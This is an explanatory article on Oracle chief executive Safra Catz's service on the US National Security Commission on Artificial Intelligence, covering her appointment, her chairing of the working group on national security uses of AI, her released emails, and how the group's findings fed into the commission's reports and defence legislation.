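# Safra Catz on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

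## The commission and Catz's appointment

Safra Catz, then chief executive of the software company Oracle, was one of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal body that advised Congress and the President on AI from 2019 to 2021. Devin Nunes, a Republican congressman from California who then chaired the House Intelligence Committee, appointed her in November 2018. She later chaired the commission's working group on the use of AI in national security.

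### The law behind the commission

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy and spending. The act became law on August 13, 2018. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that American officials were increasingly worried at the time that China would overtake the United States in AI. The Pentagon had already set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to speed up the use of AI across the armed services.

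Congress placed the commission "in the executive branch" but called it an independent establishment, and it belonged to no department. Government lawyers later stressed that the President "exerts no control over the Commission's functioning." Judge Trevor McFadden reviewed these points in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an early ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia in a lawsuit over the commission's records. The plaintiff, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), is a nonprofit that works on privacy and open government. The Pentagon funded the commission, up to a limit of $10 million, and transferred the money on December 26, 2018, according to EPIC's *Index of Exhibits* (2019), a bundle of documents filed with the lawsuit. McFadden noted that this funding did not make the commission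 part of the Pentagon.

Congress asked the commission to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI and related technologies, so as to meet the country's national security and defense needs. Section 1051 then listed ten topics for review:

- American competitiveness in AI, including public-private partnerships and investment
- ways to keep a technological advantage
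- international cooperation and competition, including foreign investment in AI
- ways to encourage basic and advanced research
- education and incentives to attract skilled workers
- the risks of military AI, including the laws of war and the danger of escalation
- ethics in future defense uses
- data standards and the sharing of training data
- how AI will evolve and how to manage it
- anything else the commissioners thought relevant to the common defense

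The commission's brief is broad, and ethics is one of its ten items. The first item covers dealings between the government and private companies, so the commission's subject included the business of firms like Oracle from the start.

The act required the commissioners to send the President and Congress a first report within 180 days, by February 9, 2019, and fuller reports by August 13 of 2019 and 2020. The reports had to be public but could include a classified annex. The commission was late with the first two, though its own briefing slides had a different schedule, with the first report due in May 2019. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners issued an initial report in July 2019 and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020 before the final one. They also issued quarterly memos and a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic, because they did not want to hold back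 their advice until the end.

The commission's end date also changed. Section 1051 set it at October 1, 2020, and a bill before Congress when McFadden ruled in December 2019 would have extended it through March 2021. The commission lasted until October 2021. The commissioners approved their final report on March 1, 2021, according to EPIC's account of the case. They planned to spend the remaining months helping the White House, Congress and the JAIC act on it, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

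### What a commissioner could do

A commissioner could hear briefings, some of them classified, develop proposals with colleagues, and vote on the commission's recommendations. EPIC disagreed with the government on nearly every other point in the lawsuit, but accepted its description of the commission as "purely advisory in nature," with no independent authority. Congress and the President could ignore the commission's advice.

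Catz could vote to recommend a change at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), but she could not order one, because the commission's recommendations were not binding. Regulators have more power. Mignon Clyburn, another of the 15 commissioners, had earlier sat on the Federal Communications Commission, which makes rules that telephone and broadcasting companies must obey. Commissioners also differed from officials in charge of programs, who have staff and budgets to carry out policy. Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in December 2018 that the JAIC would "help bring into reality recommendations" that came from the commission.

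Section 1051 treated commissioners as federal employees, and each held the seat personally for the life of the commission. The Pentagon chose Andrew Moore, for example, in November 2018, when Moore was still dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. By the time the commission first met, Moore was running AI at Google's cloud business and had kept the seat. Oracle likewise had no seat in law, but Catz was still running the company, and the press treated commissioners as company representatives. Multichannel News' *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission* described Clyburn as joining "representatives from Amazon, Google, Oracle and Microsoft."

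### Who chose the 15

The leaders of six congressional committees appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners. The chair and the ranking minority member of the House and Senate committees on armed services, intelligence, and commerce each chose one. The Secretary of Defense chose two more, and the Secretary of Commerce chose one.

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in November 2018, so the committee chairs were Republicans and the ranking members were Democrats. Each party therefore filled six of the 12 congressionally appointed seats.

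| Committee | Republican leader's choice | Democratic leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt (Mac Thornberry) | Eric Horvitz (Adam Smith) |
| Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland (Jim Inhofe) | Robert Work (Jack Reed) |
| House Intelligence | Safra Catz (Devin Nunes) | Steve Chien (Adam Schiff) |
| Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny (Richard Burr) | Chris Darby (Mark Warner) |
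| House Energy and Commerce | Andy Jassy (Greg Walden) | Mignon Clyburn (Frank Pallone) |
| Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths (John Thune) | Ken Ford (Bill Nelson) |

For the other three seats, NSCAI credited two members of President Trump's cabinet: Defense Secretary James Mattis for choosing William Mark and Andrew Moore, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross for choosing Gilman Louie. The 15 choices can fairly be described as six by Republican leaders, six by Democrats and three by the administration, or as nine by Republicans and six by Democrats. Neither count shows the commissioners' own politics.

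When Democrats took over the House in January 2019, Nunes, Thornberry and Walden lost their committee chairs, but the commissioners they had chosen stayed. Catz, whom Nunes had chosen, served for more than two years after he lost his chair.

Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, first picked Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve, a Warner spokeswoman confirmed to Inside Defense, and Warner named Darby instead. Inside Defense did not report the committee's reasoning. It may have been that the Constitution bars sitting members of Congress from holding federal office, since the commission sat in the executive branch and its members counted as federal employees. Heinrich still attended the first meeting as a guest to talk about what Congress had intended. Leading a large technology company did not disqualify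 Catz or Jassy, even though their companies were then fighting in court over a Pentagon cloud program.

### The commissioners and Catz's qualifications

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chair.

Seven of the 15 members, including Schmidt, came from technology companies or technology investing. Catz ran Oracle and Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratories, and Moore had just joined Google. Louie was a venture capitalist who had founded In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed fund that invests in technology useful to the intelligence agencies, and Darby led it at the time.

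Work and three others were known mainly for their work in government. McFarland had been an assistant secretary in charge of buying weapons and equipment, Clyburn an FCC commissioner, and Matheny the director of the intelligence agencies' advanced research office.

The remaining four came from universities and research institutes. Griffiths was president of Dakota State University. Chien led the AI group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs space missions for NASA. Ford headed the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and Mark ran the computing division of SRI International, a research institute in California. Horvitz could as easily be placed in this group, since he had been president of the main professional association for AI researchers.

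The House Intelligence Committee listed Catz's posts when it announced her appointment. She was chief executive of Oracle, had sat on its board since 2001, and had earlier been its president and chief financial officer. She was also a director of the Walt Disney Company and a former director of the bank HSBC. The rest of the short announcement describes the commission. Nunes did not say in it why he chose Catz or claim that she had expertise in AI.

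NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) includes a December 2018 draft biography of Catz among the internal papers released through EPIC's lawsuit. Catz had worked from 1986 at the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, where she became a managing director, and held degrees from the University of Pennsylvania's business and law schools. According to the draft, she was co-chief executive of Oracle and responsible for its global operations. The draft doesn't mention any AI research either, whereas the next biography in the file, Chien's, describes decades of work on software that plans the activities of spacecraft.

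Catz was not alone in this. Jassy's biography also describes a business executive, and McFarland's describes a procurement official. The commission had to consider investment and how the government works with companies, so it had some use for people who knew how large organizations buy and sell technology. That is a plausible reason for appointing Catz, but Nunes did not give it in the announcement.

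### Working groups, plenaries and lines of effort

The commission first met on March 11, 2019. It planned to hold plenary meetings of all the commissioners through the year, with smaller working groups meeting more often. The full commission met again in closed sessions in May, July and October 2019 and in January 2020.

The commissioners sorted themselves into four working groups, whose early findings were to feed the interim report that autumn, as ExecutiveGov reported from the commission's initial report. Their subjects are clear from the agenda of the July plenary, which Kelsey Atherton covered in C4ISRNET's *Why won’t the National Security Commission share its thoughts on AI?*:

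- keeping American leadership in AI research
- using AI for national security, the group that Catz chaired
- preparing citizens for AI
- keeping a competitive advantage

Three special projects spanned the groups, including one on responsible and ethical use. By July the commission and its groups had received more than 100 briefings.

The commissioners grouped their recommendations into what they called lines of effort. The interim report of November 2019 had five. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), issued the following March, covered six areas: research spending, faster use of AI in the Defense Department, the workforce, hardware and 5G networks, cooperation with allies, and ethics. By the autumn of 2020 there were seven lines of effort, with threat analysis added. They still clearly reflected the earlier working groups. Research became the first line of effort, Catz's subject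 became the second, "Apply AI to National Security Missions," and preparing citizens narrowed to training and recruiting talent. Ethics, a special project in 2019, now had its own line.

Each line of effort had a working group, whose chair brought its proposals to the plenary. The Federal Register's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020) sets out the procedure for the online plenary on October 8, 2020. After the chairs presented, the whole commission would deliberate and vote on what to include in its interim report, and a group's proposal would become the commission's advice only with that vote.

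The meeting was scheduled to last two and a half hours and had seven lines of effort to cover, which left about 20 minutes for each, or less after opening remarks. That is enough time to approve or reject a proposal but hardly enough to write one, so most of the drafting must have happened earlier, in the groups and among the staff. As a group chair, Catz was better placed to influence the work at that stage than in the plenary, where she was one of 15 commissioners.

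## Chairing the group on military and intelligence use of AI

Catz chaired the Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in National Security AI Application, which the staff called Working Group 2. Its other members were Ken Ford, Katharina McFarland, Andy Jassy and Steve Chien. The group had five of the 15 commissioners, more than any of the other three working groups.

NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2019), a set of meeting summaries from several groups, states that this group's objective was to find "concrete steps" to keep the United States ahead in using AI for national security and defense. The group would look at how the armed forces and intelligence agencies already used AI and at the threat from other countries' AI. It would then recommend changes in three areas: how the national security agencies are organized and governed, how they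 buy and apply AI, and what money and other resources they need.

Catz's *AI Commission* (2019) is a file of 27 emails she sent between April 15 and September 8, 2019, which the commission released because of EPIC's lawsuit. Most are a line or two long. Many only thank someone or confirm an arrangement, but in a few Catz chose what the group would hear about and who would attend.

### The first meeting and the research plan

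The group first met on April 26, 2019, in McLean, Virginia, at the offices of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. The staff asked Catz and McFarland to arrive early so that a security officer could clear them for the most sensitive material. The agenda, in NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in National Security AI Application* (2020), has five briefings, all classified:

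- a two-hour session with the intelligence agencies
- the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main statement of its priorities
- the Pentagon's AI strategy and the founding of the JAIC, with the center's director, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, and Colonel Drew Cukor of Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video
- the AI research campaign of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency
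- the intelligence agencies' plan to help their analysts with machines

The commissioners had the last two hours to themselves to choose issues for the May plenary and "hard questions" for the group to pursue. Their briefing book contained the strategy documents behind several of the briefings and a section for a "strategic framing discussion." NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2020) includes the book's table of contents.

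On May 3 a staff member sent the group a draft summary and promised a plan for the next six months of research. Catz replied to everyone on May 7, inviting commissioners who had missed the meeting to send any ideas they had about the plan.

The staff sent the draft plan to Catz and McFarland on May 13 and arranged a call for two days later to get "guidance on how we structure the next six months." Before the call, Catz wrote back only to thank them and ask about the dial-in number, so she made any comments on the plan by phone. Afterward the staff used the call and the April meeting to write talking points for her to use at the May 20 plenary. Catz replied, "Looks good." She may have supplied some of the ideas on the call.

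### Choosing the briefings

Two days after the plenary, Catz told the staff that she and McFarland wanted to meet again with someone whose name the commission later redacted. A staff member asked whether she wanted a small separate meeting or a place on the group's June agenda, and whether she had any topics in mind. Catz wanted the whole working group there, and more focus on "what they know about China AI."

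The group met on June 11 at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery and maps for the military and the intelligence agencies. Jassy could not attend. The NGA helped find the outside speakers and invited the commissioners to its morning intelligence briefing and a tour of its operations center. The commission redacted the staff's description of what the meeting would cover, so it is unclear whether the briefing on China took place that day.

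The staff also brought a proposed method for judging how ready each government department was to use AI. They had adapted it from a model that Robert Grossman of the University of Chicago had devised to assess how well an organization can take up new technology. They sent it to the commissioners the day before the meeting. Catz found it interesting and added that she would "need to think about it for a while to fully understand it." Her emails contain no later comment on it. The day after the meeting, she agreed to sign a staff-drafted thank-you letter to the NGA's director.

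At the July 11 plenary, Catz spoke with an official from the Defense Department's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis (OCEA). The official wrote to her that evening to offer a longer briefing. Catz told Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, that the official had been "quite rushed" and that the group "could benefit from a deeper discussion." Bajraktari offered to set up a meeting during one of Catz's trips to Washington before September, but she preferred to wait for the next working group meeting.

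At that meeting, on September 9, OCEA had the longest briefing of the day, 75 minutes, according to the agenda in NSCAI's *Working Group 3* (2020), a collection of working group papers. Catz had asked for the time and Bajraktari had agreed, so she very probably affected what the group heard. In both May and July, she could have had a smaller meeting but chose to include the other members.

### Setting the agenda and writing the findings

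A chair who asks for a briefing on China makes the group's report more likely to discuss China, but the request does not determine what the report will say about it. The substantive parts of Catz's emails are almost all about subjects, speakers and attendance. The staff drafted the research plan, the talking points, the questions for briefers and the summaries.

Catz returned a marked-up document named "NSCAI Framework Beliefs" to Bajraktari, McFarland and another staff member on August 19, the one clear case of her editing a text. She described her changes as "Mostly reordering and small edits" and added, "Feel free to ignore." The title suggests a list of shared positions, and the workforce group also had "statements of belief" to finish at its September meeting. Catz's edited copy is not in the file, which skips 13 page numbers just after her email. Reordering can change a document's emphasis,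 so it is unclear from her description how much the edits mattered.

On August 12, Catz wrote to a staff member under the subject line "Sent from the wrong email," asking for an answer "on the jaic" to be sent to her commission address. She had evidently sent a question from another account. The file contains neither the question nor the answer, so it is unclear whether she was asking about the JAIC's policies or about a meeting time.

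More than a third of the file's 67 pages are a newsletter on China. A sender whose name the commission redacted had compiled 40 articles and reports critical of the Chinese Communist Party and emailed them to a list of "Friends" on August 11. Catz replied "Thank you!!", but her reply doesn't show that she agreed with the newsletter. The two articles she passed on herself that summer are better evidence of what interested her. One was about China Telecom rerouting European mobile data, and the other was about how to avoid damaging AI research. She didn't write what she thought the government should do about either issue.

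### The September meeting at the Pentagon

By September the group was preparing its part of the commission's interim report, due in November. Catz, McFarland and Chien attended the September 9 meeting at the Pentagon, and Jassy joined by secure video link. The summary does not list Ford, the group's fifth member.

Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, opened with the Third Offset Strategy, an effort he had led at the Pentagon to stay ahead of China and Russia through technologies such as AI. Three days earlier he had asked Catz if he could stay all day to hear the armed services describe their plans, and she replied that she would be "thrilled, obviously." Senior officers and officials from the Joint Staff, Army, Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps then spoke about their work on AI. The commissioners had two and a half hours at the end to discuss what they had heard, a staff research memo,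 and the interim report.

The staff summarized the day in a two-page draft with six conclusions. They wrote that the commissioners "noted" these points, but the draft does not show who made each one, so none of the wording can be credited to Catz.

The United States could no longer take its technological superiority for granted. China and Russia had both decided that whichever country mastered AI would gain great strategic advantages. The American government had set the right direction but needed to move faster. OCEA's briefing that day was about strategic competitors, so Catz's request in July may well have contributed to this conclusion.

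**Adoption at scale.** The armed forces and intelligence agencies had to use AI widely to keep their military advantage. The staff said that AI would let the agencies understand events, operate and carry out missions faster. They would have to do so within the laws of armed conflict and in keeping with democratic values.

As with earlier changes in military technology, only senior leaders could overcome the cultural and organizational barriers to AI. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should identify civilian and military leaders with enough influence over budgets to pay for their AI strategies.

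People working on AI across the agencies were making progress, but their programs were small and "on the periphery." Good results in one program would not spread to the rest of an agency by themselves. This is the best argument for the conclusion about leadership, since the head of a small program cannot move money between departments.

The Pentagon's buying process was designed for physical equipment, with long development followed by successive rounds of testing. AI needed quick, repeated cycles of buying, building, testing and use. The staff also blamed a "peacetime mentality" and a risk-averse culture. They planned to work out recommendations on procurement with McFarland, a former Pentagon acquisition official, rather than with Catz.

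The agencies needed AI reliable enough to trust, and the group proposed a minimum standard for adopting it. Once a system met the standard, the agencies should be more willing to accept risk.

Most of the day's speakers were officials responsible for the programs under discussion. They knew the obstacles well, which gives some weight to the conclusions about budgets and procurement, but they were also likely to favor more support for their own work. None of the sessions was specifically about testing or safety, so the basis for the standard on reliability is less clear.

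### The test for adopting an AI system

Under the proposed minimum, a system should be able to decide or respond "faster and as accurately as a human." The group added that the system must have "adequate reliability and safety assurances."

Suppose that an intelligence agency wants to use software to look for missile launchers in satellite images. It gives analysts and the software the same 1,000 images, of which 100 contain a launcher. These are invented results:

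| | Analysts | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 | 75 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms | 30 | 15 |
| Images judged correctly | 960 | 960 |
| Time per image | 10 minutes | 2 seconds |

The software is as accurate as the analysts, at 96%, and much faster, so it passes the first part of the test. It would have failed at any speed if it had judged only 940 images correctly. The agency also could not reject it merely for making mistakes, because the analysts make just as many.

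But the software misses two and a half times as many launchers as the analysts. That would be a serious weakness in a system meant to warn of an attack. If the agency were choosing targets for a strike, it might care more about false alarms, where the software does better. The group did not say which kind of error should count, or whether a system that helps choose targets should meet a higher standard than one that sorts images for a person to check.

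Because the software works faster, it would make more mistakes than an analyst but also find more launchers. In an eight-hour shift, an analyst would get through 48 images, make about two mistakes and find about four launchers. The software would get through 14,400 images, make 576 mistakes and find about 1,080 launchers. Whether the agency is better off depends on how people use the software's answers. The false alarms may do little harm if analysts have time to check each reported launcher, but the same error rate could be dangerous if the military acts on the reports automatically.

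The word "adequate" is the hardest part of the test to apply. The software might do well on clear images and badly in snow, or an enemy might learn to fool it with decoys. The agency would have to decide how many such conditions to test and how much failure to accept. The group gave no figure and did not say who should decide.

The call for more tolerance of risk applies only to systems that already meet the minimum standard of accuracy, so it does not lower that standard. A sensible reading is that an agency should not demand perfection from a machine when it does not demand it from people. Delay also carries risk, since analysts miss launchers in images they never have time to open. Still, an official under pressure to accept more risk could settle for weaker assurances and call them adequate. A two-page summary could hardly set a standard for every use, but without one the test is much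 clearer about how quickly agencies should act than about how safe their systems must be.

### Gaps in the released papers

The commission withheld only the name of a commissioner's aide from the September 9 summary, according to NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020), a list of redactions and the legal reasons for them. It cut much more from a summary of the research group's June meeting, including several points the commissioners had agreed on, arguing that releasing them would discourage frank discussion. It gave the same reason for removing the draft questions from the April 26 agenda of Catz's group.

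The redactions in her emails are more of a problem because they cover the main points the group planned to present in May and the questions the staff suggested for the June and September briefings. Readers can see that Catz approved the talking points but not what they were.

The released emails also make it hard to tell how Catz and McFarland divided the work. According to NSCAI (2020), the cover letter for the November 2020 release, EPIC's narrowed request asked for messages from Catz and four other commissioners, but not from McFarland. The staff, however, usually wrote to Catz and McFarland together about the group's plans.

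All the emails described here come from that November release, which ends on September 8, 2019, the day before the Pentagon meeting. EPIC lists a second file of Catz's emails, released on February 26, 2021. In NSCAI (2021), the cover letter for that release, general counsel Michael Lueptow wrote that the commission had finished processing EPIC's request, except for records that other agencies still had to review. The commission released 153 pages that month and withheld another 47 in full. The released pages also include Schmidt's emails and other papers, and Lueptow did not give separate figures for Catz.

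## From the group's findings to the commission's recommendations

The commission included several conclusions from Catz's group almost word for word in its interim report of November 2019. In 2020 it built on them by proposing changes to how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies choose and pay for new technology, and Congress adopted some of these proposals. Catz presented part of this work in public, but the proposals were collective work, and few of her remarks show her own views.

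### The first two reports

The initial report of July 31, 2019, which EPIC filed among its exhibits, is a four-page update for the leaders of Congress. The commissioners listed their meetings but made no recommendations yet. They planned to assess the situation until November, analyze it through much of 2020, and then decide what to recommend. On applying AI, they wrote only that Catz's group was studying how the government could adopt it "at speed and scale," including through changes to policy, process and organization. The group was already considering reorganization before its September meeting.

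Congress had asked the commission to produce a preliminary assessment next. In NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), the commissioners offered principles and early judgments but said they were not ready to propose major reorganizations or rank spending priorities. Seven of the judgments are in the chapter on applying AI to national security.

The staff had left the September 9 meeting with orders to work the group's research memo into this report. According to NSCAI's summary of that meeting, they were to share a draft by September 27 and get the commissioners' comments by phone the following week. All six of the group's conclusions reappear in some form:

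| The group in September | The commission in November |
|---|---|
| The US can no longer take its technological superiority for granted | Rivals have caught up, and agencies must "urgently accelerate" their efforts |
| The armed forces and intelligence agencies must adopt AI widely | AI can help them carry out their main missions, "if we let it" |
| Only senior leaders can overcome the barriers | The same, in similar words |
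| Small successful programs will not change whole agencies | The same, with the same phrase about "critical mass" |
| The buying process does not suit AI | The same, again blaming a "peacetime mentality" |
| AI must be trustworthy, and as accurate as a person | Agencies must field AI rapidly, which requires investment in reliable systems |

The last conclusion changed the most. In September the staff wrote that "trustworthy and reliable AI is an operational necessity." By November the commissioners were instead describing "rapidly fielding AI" as the necessity. They acknowledged a tension between speed and safety, but warned against letting technical hurdles become "excuses for inaction." They also dropped the group's requirement that a system be at least as accurate as a human. The chapter also omits the September condition that AI should serve the agencies within the laws of armed conflict,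 although the commissioners discussed ethics in a separate section and made the rule of law one of their principles.

The change was only partly a retreat on safety. The November chapter has more detail on testing and calls for work on both accidental errors and deliberate attacks. The September standard was vague, but an agency could fail to meet it, and the published chapter has no equivalent. It is unclear who made the change or whether Catz objected.

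The commissioners added evidence on procurement. An application might take two weeks to develop, but getting permission to share the data it needed could then take more than six months. Permission to run it on an existing network could take another six months to a year, and software updates several months more. The chapter also adds two judgments to the September conclusions: the Pentagon's computing and data systems were too weak to support AI, and agencies made too little use of commercial AI for routine office work.

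### From early judgments to proposals

The commission's first-quarter recommendations, in March 2020, were meant for immediate use in that year's budget and defense bill. Three concerned applying AI at the Pentagon: the commissioners wanted a steering committee on emerging technology, a higher place in the hierarchy for the JAIC, and a three-star general or admiral with operational experience to keep running the center. They explained that these proposals followed from the November judgments about AI's usefulness, bureaucracy and leadership, so the proposals can be traced back to the September meeting.

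In July the commissioners turned to changes that would take longer. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* has six proposals on application:

- a classified annex to the National Defense Strategy, setting out which technologies the Pentagon should pursue and for what military problems
- oversight of that plan by the steering committee
- AI in all major military exercises
- money for units that experiment with AI
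- a list of administrative jobs suitable for automation
- incentives to use commercial AI for office work

NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020) was also the second interim report that Congress had required. It has seven proposals on applying AI, three for the Pentagon's technology chief and four for the intelligence agencies. According to Breaking Defense, Schmidt told reporters that the commission had timed the report to influence the coming defense act. He also wanted both presidential campaigns to have the ideas before the November election.

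The final report of March 2021 is more than 700 pages long. Its main message to the Pentagon was to put AI into use quickly or risk losing the next big war, according to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*. The commissioners wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They again proposed the steering committee, along with a White House technology council under the vice president, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021).

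### The steering committee and the JAIC

The commission believed AI projects were stalling because no senior group was pushing them across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Earlier review panels had studied the obstacles one at a time and proposed changes within the existing structure. In its first-quarter recommendations, the commission predicted that such efforts would make some offices more efficient without changing the whole department.

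Three officials would together chair the proposed steering committee: the Pentagon's deputy secretary, the second-ranking member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the principal deputy to the Director of National Intelligence. They would review what rivals were developing and choose technologies that could solve the Pentagon's most pressing problems. They could then find money for risky experiments and order changes to existing programs. For example, if a laboratory had a promising way to guide drones despite jamming, the chairs could fund a trial and tell the services to plan for the results, so the laboratory would not have to persuade each service separately.

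The commission was reviving the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which the Pentagon created in 2014 and dissolved in 2018. Officials in the same three posts had led the panel, which oversaw the search for new technologies under the Third Offset Strategy. Work was Deputy Secretary for most of the panel's existence, so the model for the proposal more likely came from him than from Catz, although the proposal belonged to her line of effort.

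Congress adopted the recommendation only in part. Section 236 of the defense act for fiscal year 2021 permitted but did not require the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee, according to *DOD: Steering committee on emerging technology*, an online summary of the provision. The commission had wanted a law so that the committee would survive changes of leadership, and an optional committee had no such protection. The provision also specified that the committee would end on October 1, 2024.

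The intelligence agencies had a smaller role in this version than the commission wanted. An amendment in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals, would let the Director of National Intelligence help establish the committee and would make the director's principal deputy a member. The commission renewed its call in March 2021, which suggests that it did not consider section 236 enough. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever set up the committee.

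The JAIC proposal had more success. The center's director reported through the Pentagon's chief information officer, and the commission wanted the director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary. It cited another Pentagon innovation office, the Strategic Capabilities Office, which had gained support and money while reporting to the deputy secretary. In June 2020 a House subcommittee approved the change. The subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, said this was "in line with the recommendations" of the commission, according to Breaking Defense (2020).

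The final defense act made the JAIC's director report to the Deputy Secretary. Catz's group had concluded that AI needed support from the top, and this provision is the clearest case of one of the group's conclusions becoming law. In 2022, the Pentagon folded the center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

### Technology chiefs for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

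The commission thought the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, had too little influence over what the armed forces bought. A laboratory could finish a promising system in a year when no program had money to test it in realistic conditions, and the work might stall before anyone learned how useful it was.

The commissioners proposed a dedicated fund to carry such projects through testing and into use. For capabilities that several services would share, they also wanted the under secretary to become co-chair and chief science adviser of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which reviews what new capabilities the armed forces need. The under secretary would also coordinate the Pentagon's search for new technologies and write the classified annex proposed in July. Each change addresses a different problem: officials may not know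 about a technology, may not ask for it, or may have no money to finish it.

The intelligence agencies had no equivalent official. The commission wanted to give the job to the director of science and technology in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies. Work told reporters that this would help the Pentagon and the agencies coordinate their AI projects at a senior level. In the new role, the director would supervise research and testing, have a fund for AI projects, and write a technology plan for the agencies.

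The chief would also set common technical standards and have the authority to enforce them. If two agencies store and label satellite images differently, software that works at one may fail at the other. Standards would help only if the agencies followed them, so the authority to enforce them probably mattered more than the title. In their last proposal on application, the commissioners urged the agencies to coordinate their use of AI on publicly available information.

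By late April 2021, 19 of the commission's recommendations had become law, as Daniel Malloy reported in *Can the US win the AI race with China?* (2021). It is unclear whether either technology chief ever received the powers the commission proposed.

### 71 recommendations or 66

The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the commissioners approved 71 draft recommendations on October 8, 2020. The report they submitted five days later had 66, as Defense One's *66 Ways to Beat China in AI* confirms.

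The difference probably comes from proposals that the commissioners postponed. Defense Daily counted 14, nine on false or harmful information spread with the help of AI and five on teaching children about AI from kindergarten through fifth grade. MeriTalk mentioned the delay only for the information proposals. If its count of 71 left out those nine but included the five on schooling, then removing the five gives 66. None of the three publications gave this explanation.

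### What the votes show about Catz

On July 20, 2020, the commissioners voted unanimously for all 35 of the second-quarter recommendations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). The meeting was the commission's first open to the public, following a court ruling. Every commissioner who voted therefore supported the recommendations as official advice and could fairly be asked to defend them.

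But the vote does not show who wrote a proposal or how strongly anyone supported it. A commissioner who cared about ten of the 35 proposals, had no opinion on 20, and disliked five could still reasonably vote yes, because a united commission would have more influence with Congress.

The same is true of the final report, on which the 15 members "reached consensus," according to NSCAI. Members could still separate themselves from part of the work. When the commission approved the report, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft noted that he had stayed out of developing the recommendations on government relations with the private sector. The other commissioners' acceptance is therefore slightly stronger evidence of agreement than if they had been forced to accept or reject the whole report, though it does not show their reasons.

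The commissioners disagreed more openly at the October 2020 meeting. The staff wanted the government to go on the offensive against disinformation from rivals such as China and Russia, and to create a center where intelligence analysts would trace its source. Schmidt strongly supported the plan, and Horvitz called the problem one of the key issues of the time. Andrew Moore of Google doubted that the commission knew how to tackle it. Katharina McFarland, who worked closely with Catz in the application group, objected that "malign AI" had no clear definition. The commissioners voted to leave the subject out of the October report and return to it later.

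Nextgov's *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S. Response to Malign AI* (2020) quotes or describes these four commissioners but does not mention Catz. The reports in Defense Daily, MeriTalk and Breaking Defense do not attribute a position to her either. She attended the meeting and presented the application proposals, so she could have joined the discussion without a reporter mentioning it. There is no good basis for putting her on either side.

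### Catz's public statements

Catz's best-known statement as a commissioner was in a press release of May 29, 2019: "There is a race on, someone is running it, and we are still stretching." She added that the country "must get serious" about AI as a national security priority. Emails released by NSCAI (2020) show that the day after the May 20 plenary, executive director Yll Bajraktari sent Catz and Work a staff member's draft of the release, which already contained the quotation. Catz replied "That's fine" that evening.

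The staff member may have taken down something Catz said at the plenary or written the line for her. The comparison with runners sounds like speech, but that is only weak evidence that she said it. The published quotation matches the draft apart from a capital letter, so she apparently did not ask for changes to the wording. It is fair to hold her to its message that the country was moving too slowly, but not to assume that she chose the exact words or that they imply a detailed policy.

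When Catz presented the proposals for the two technology chiefs to the plenary in October 2020, she said that "we believe that organization matters in outcomes." "We" most naturally means her group or the commission. The idea was already common among the commissioners, and Schmidt told reporters the following week that "it really matters how high you are in the organization." Catz's remark fits her experience of running a large company, and she may well have believed it, but in context she was summarizing the group's case. She also explained the proposal for technology scouting as a way to learn from technology "around the world."

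When the commission approved its final report in March 2021, Catz called it a "wake-up call." The phrase again shows her support for the report's urgency, but not which of its many proposals she thought most important.

Catz spoke more freely on April 29, 2021, at an online event with Work about the final report. The Atlantic Council (2021), the foreign policy institute that hosted it, billed her as a commissioner and as Oracle's chief executive. She said that American efforts to keep the lead in technology were "disparate, disconnected," and that the country did not even have a national technology strategy. The commission had called for such a strategy the previous October, so she was repeating its position in her own words.

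The moderator, David McCormick, then asked whether future generals and admirals would win their posts through expertise in AI. Catz imagined leaders who had used AI to win secret victories or prevent conflicts, including "battles we won't even know about." Her answer is better evidence of a personal view, because she was responding to a question about the future rather than presenting a proposal. It suggests she saw AI partly as a way to avoid open fighting, but a short answer at a public event doesn't show what limits, if any, she wanted on AI in weapons.

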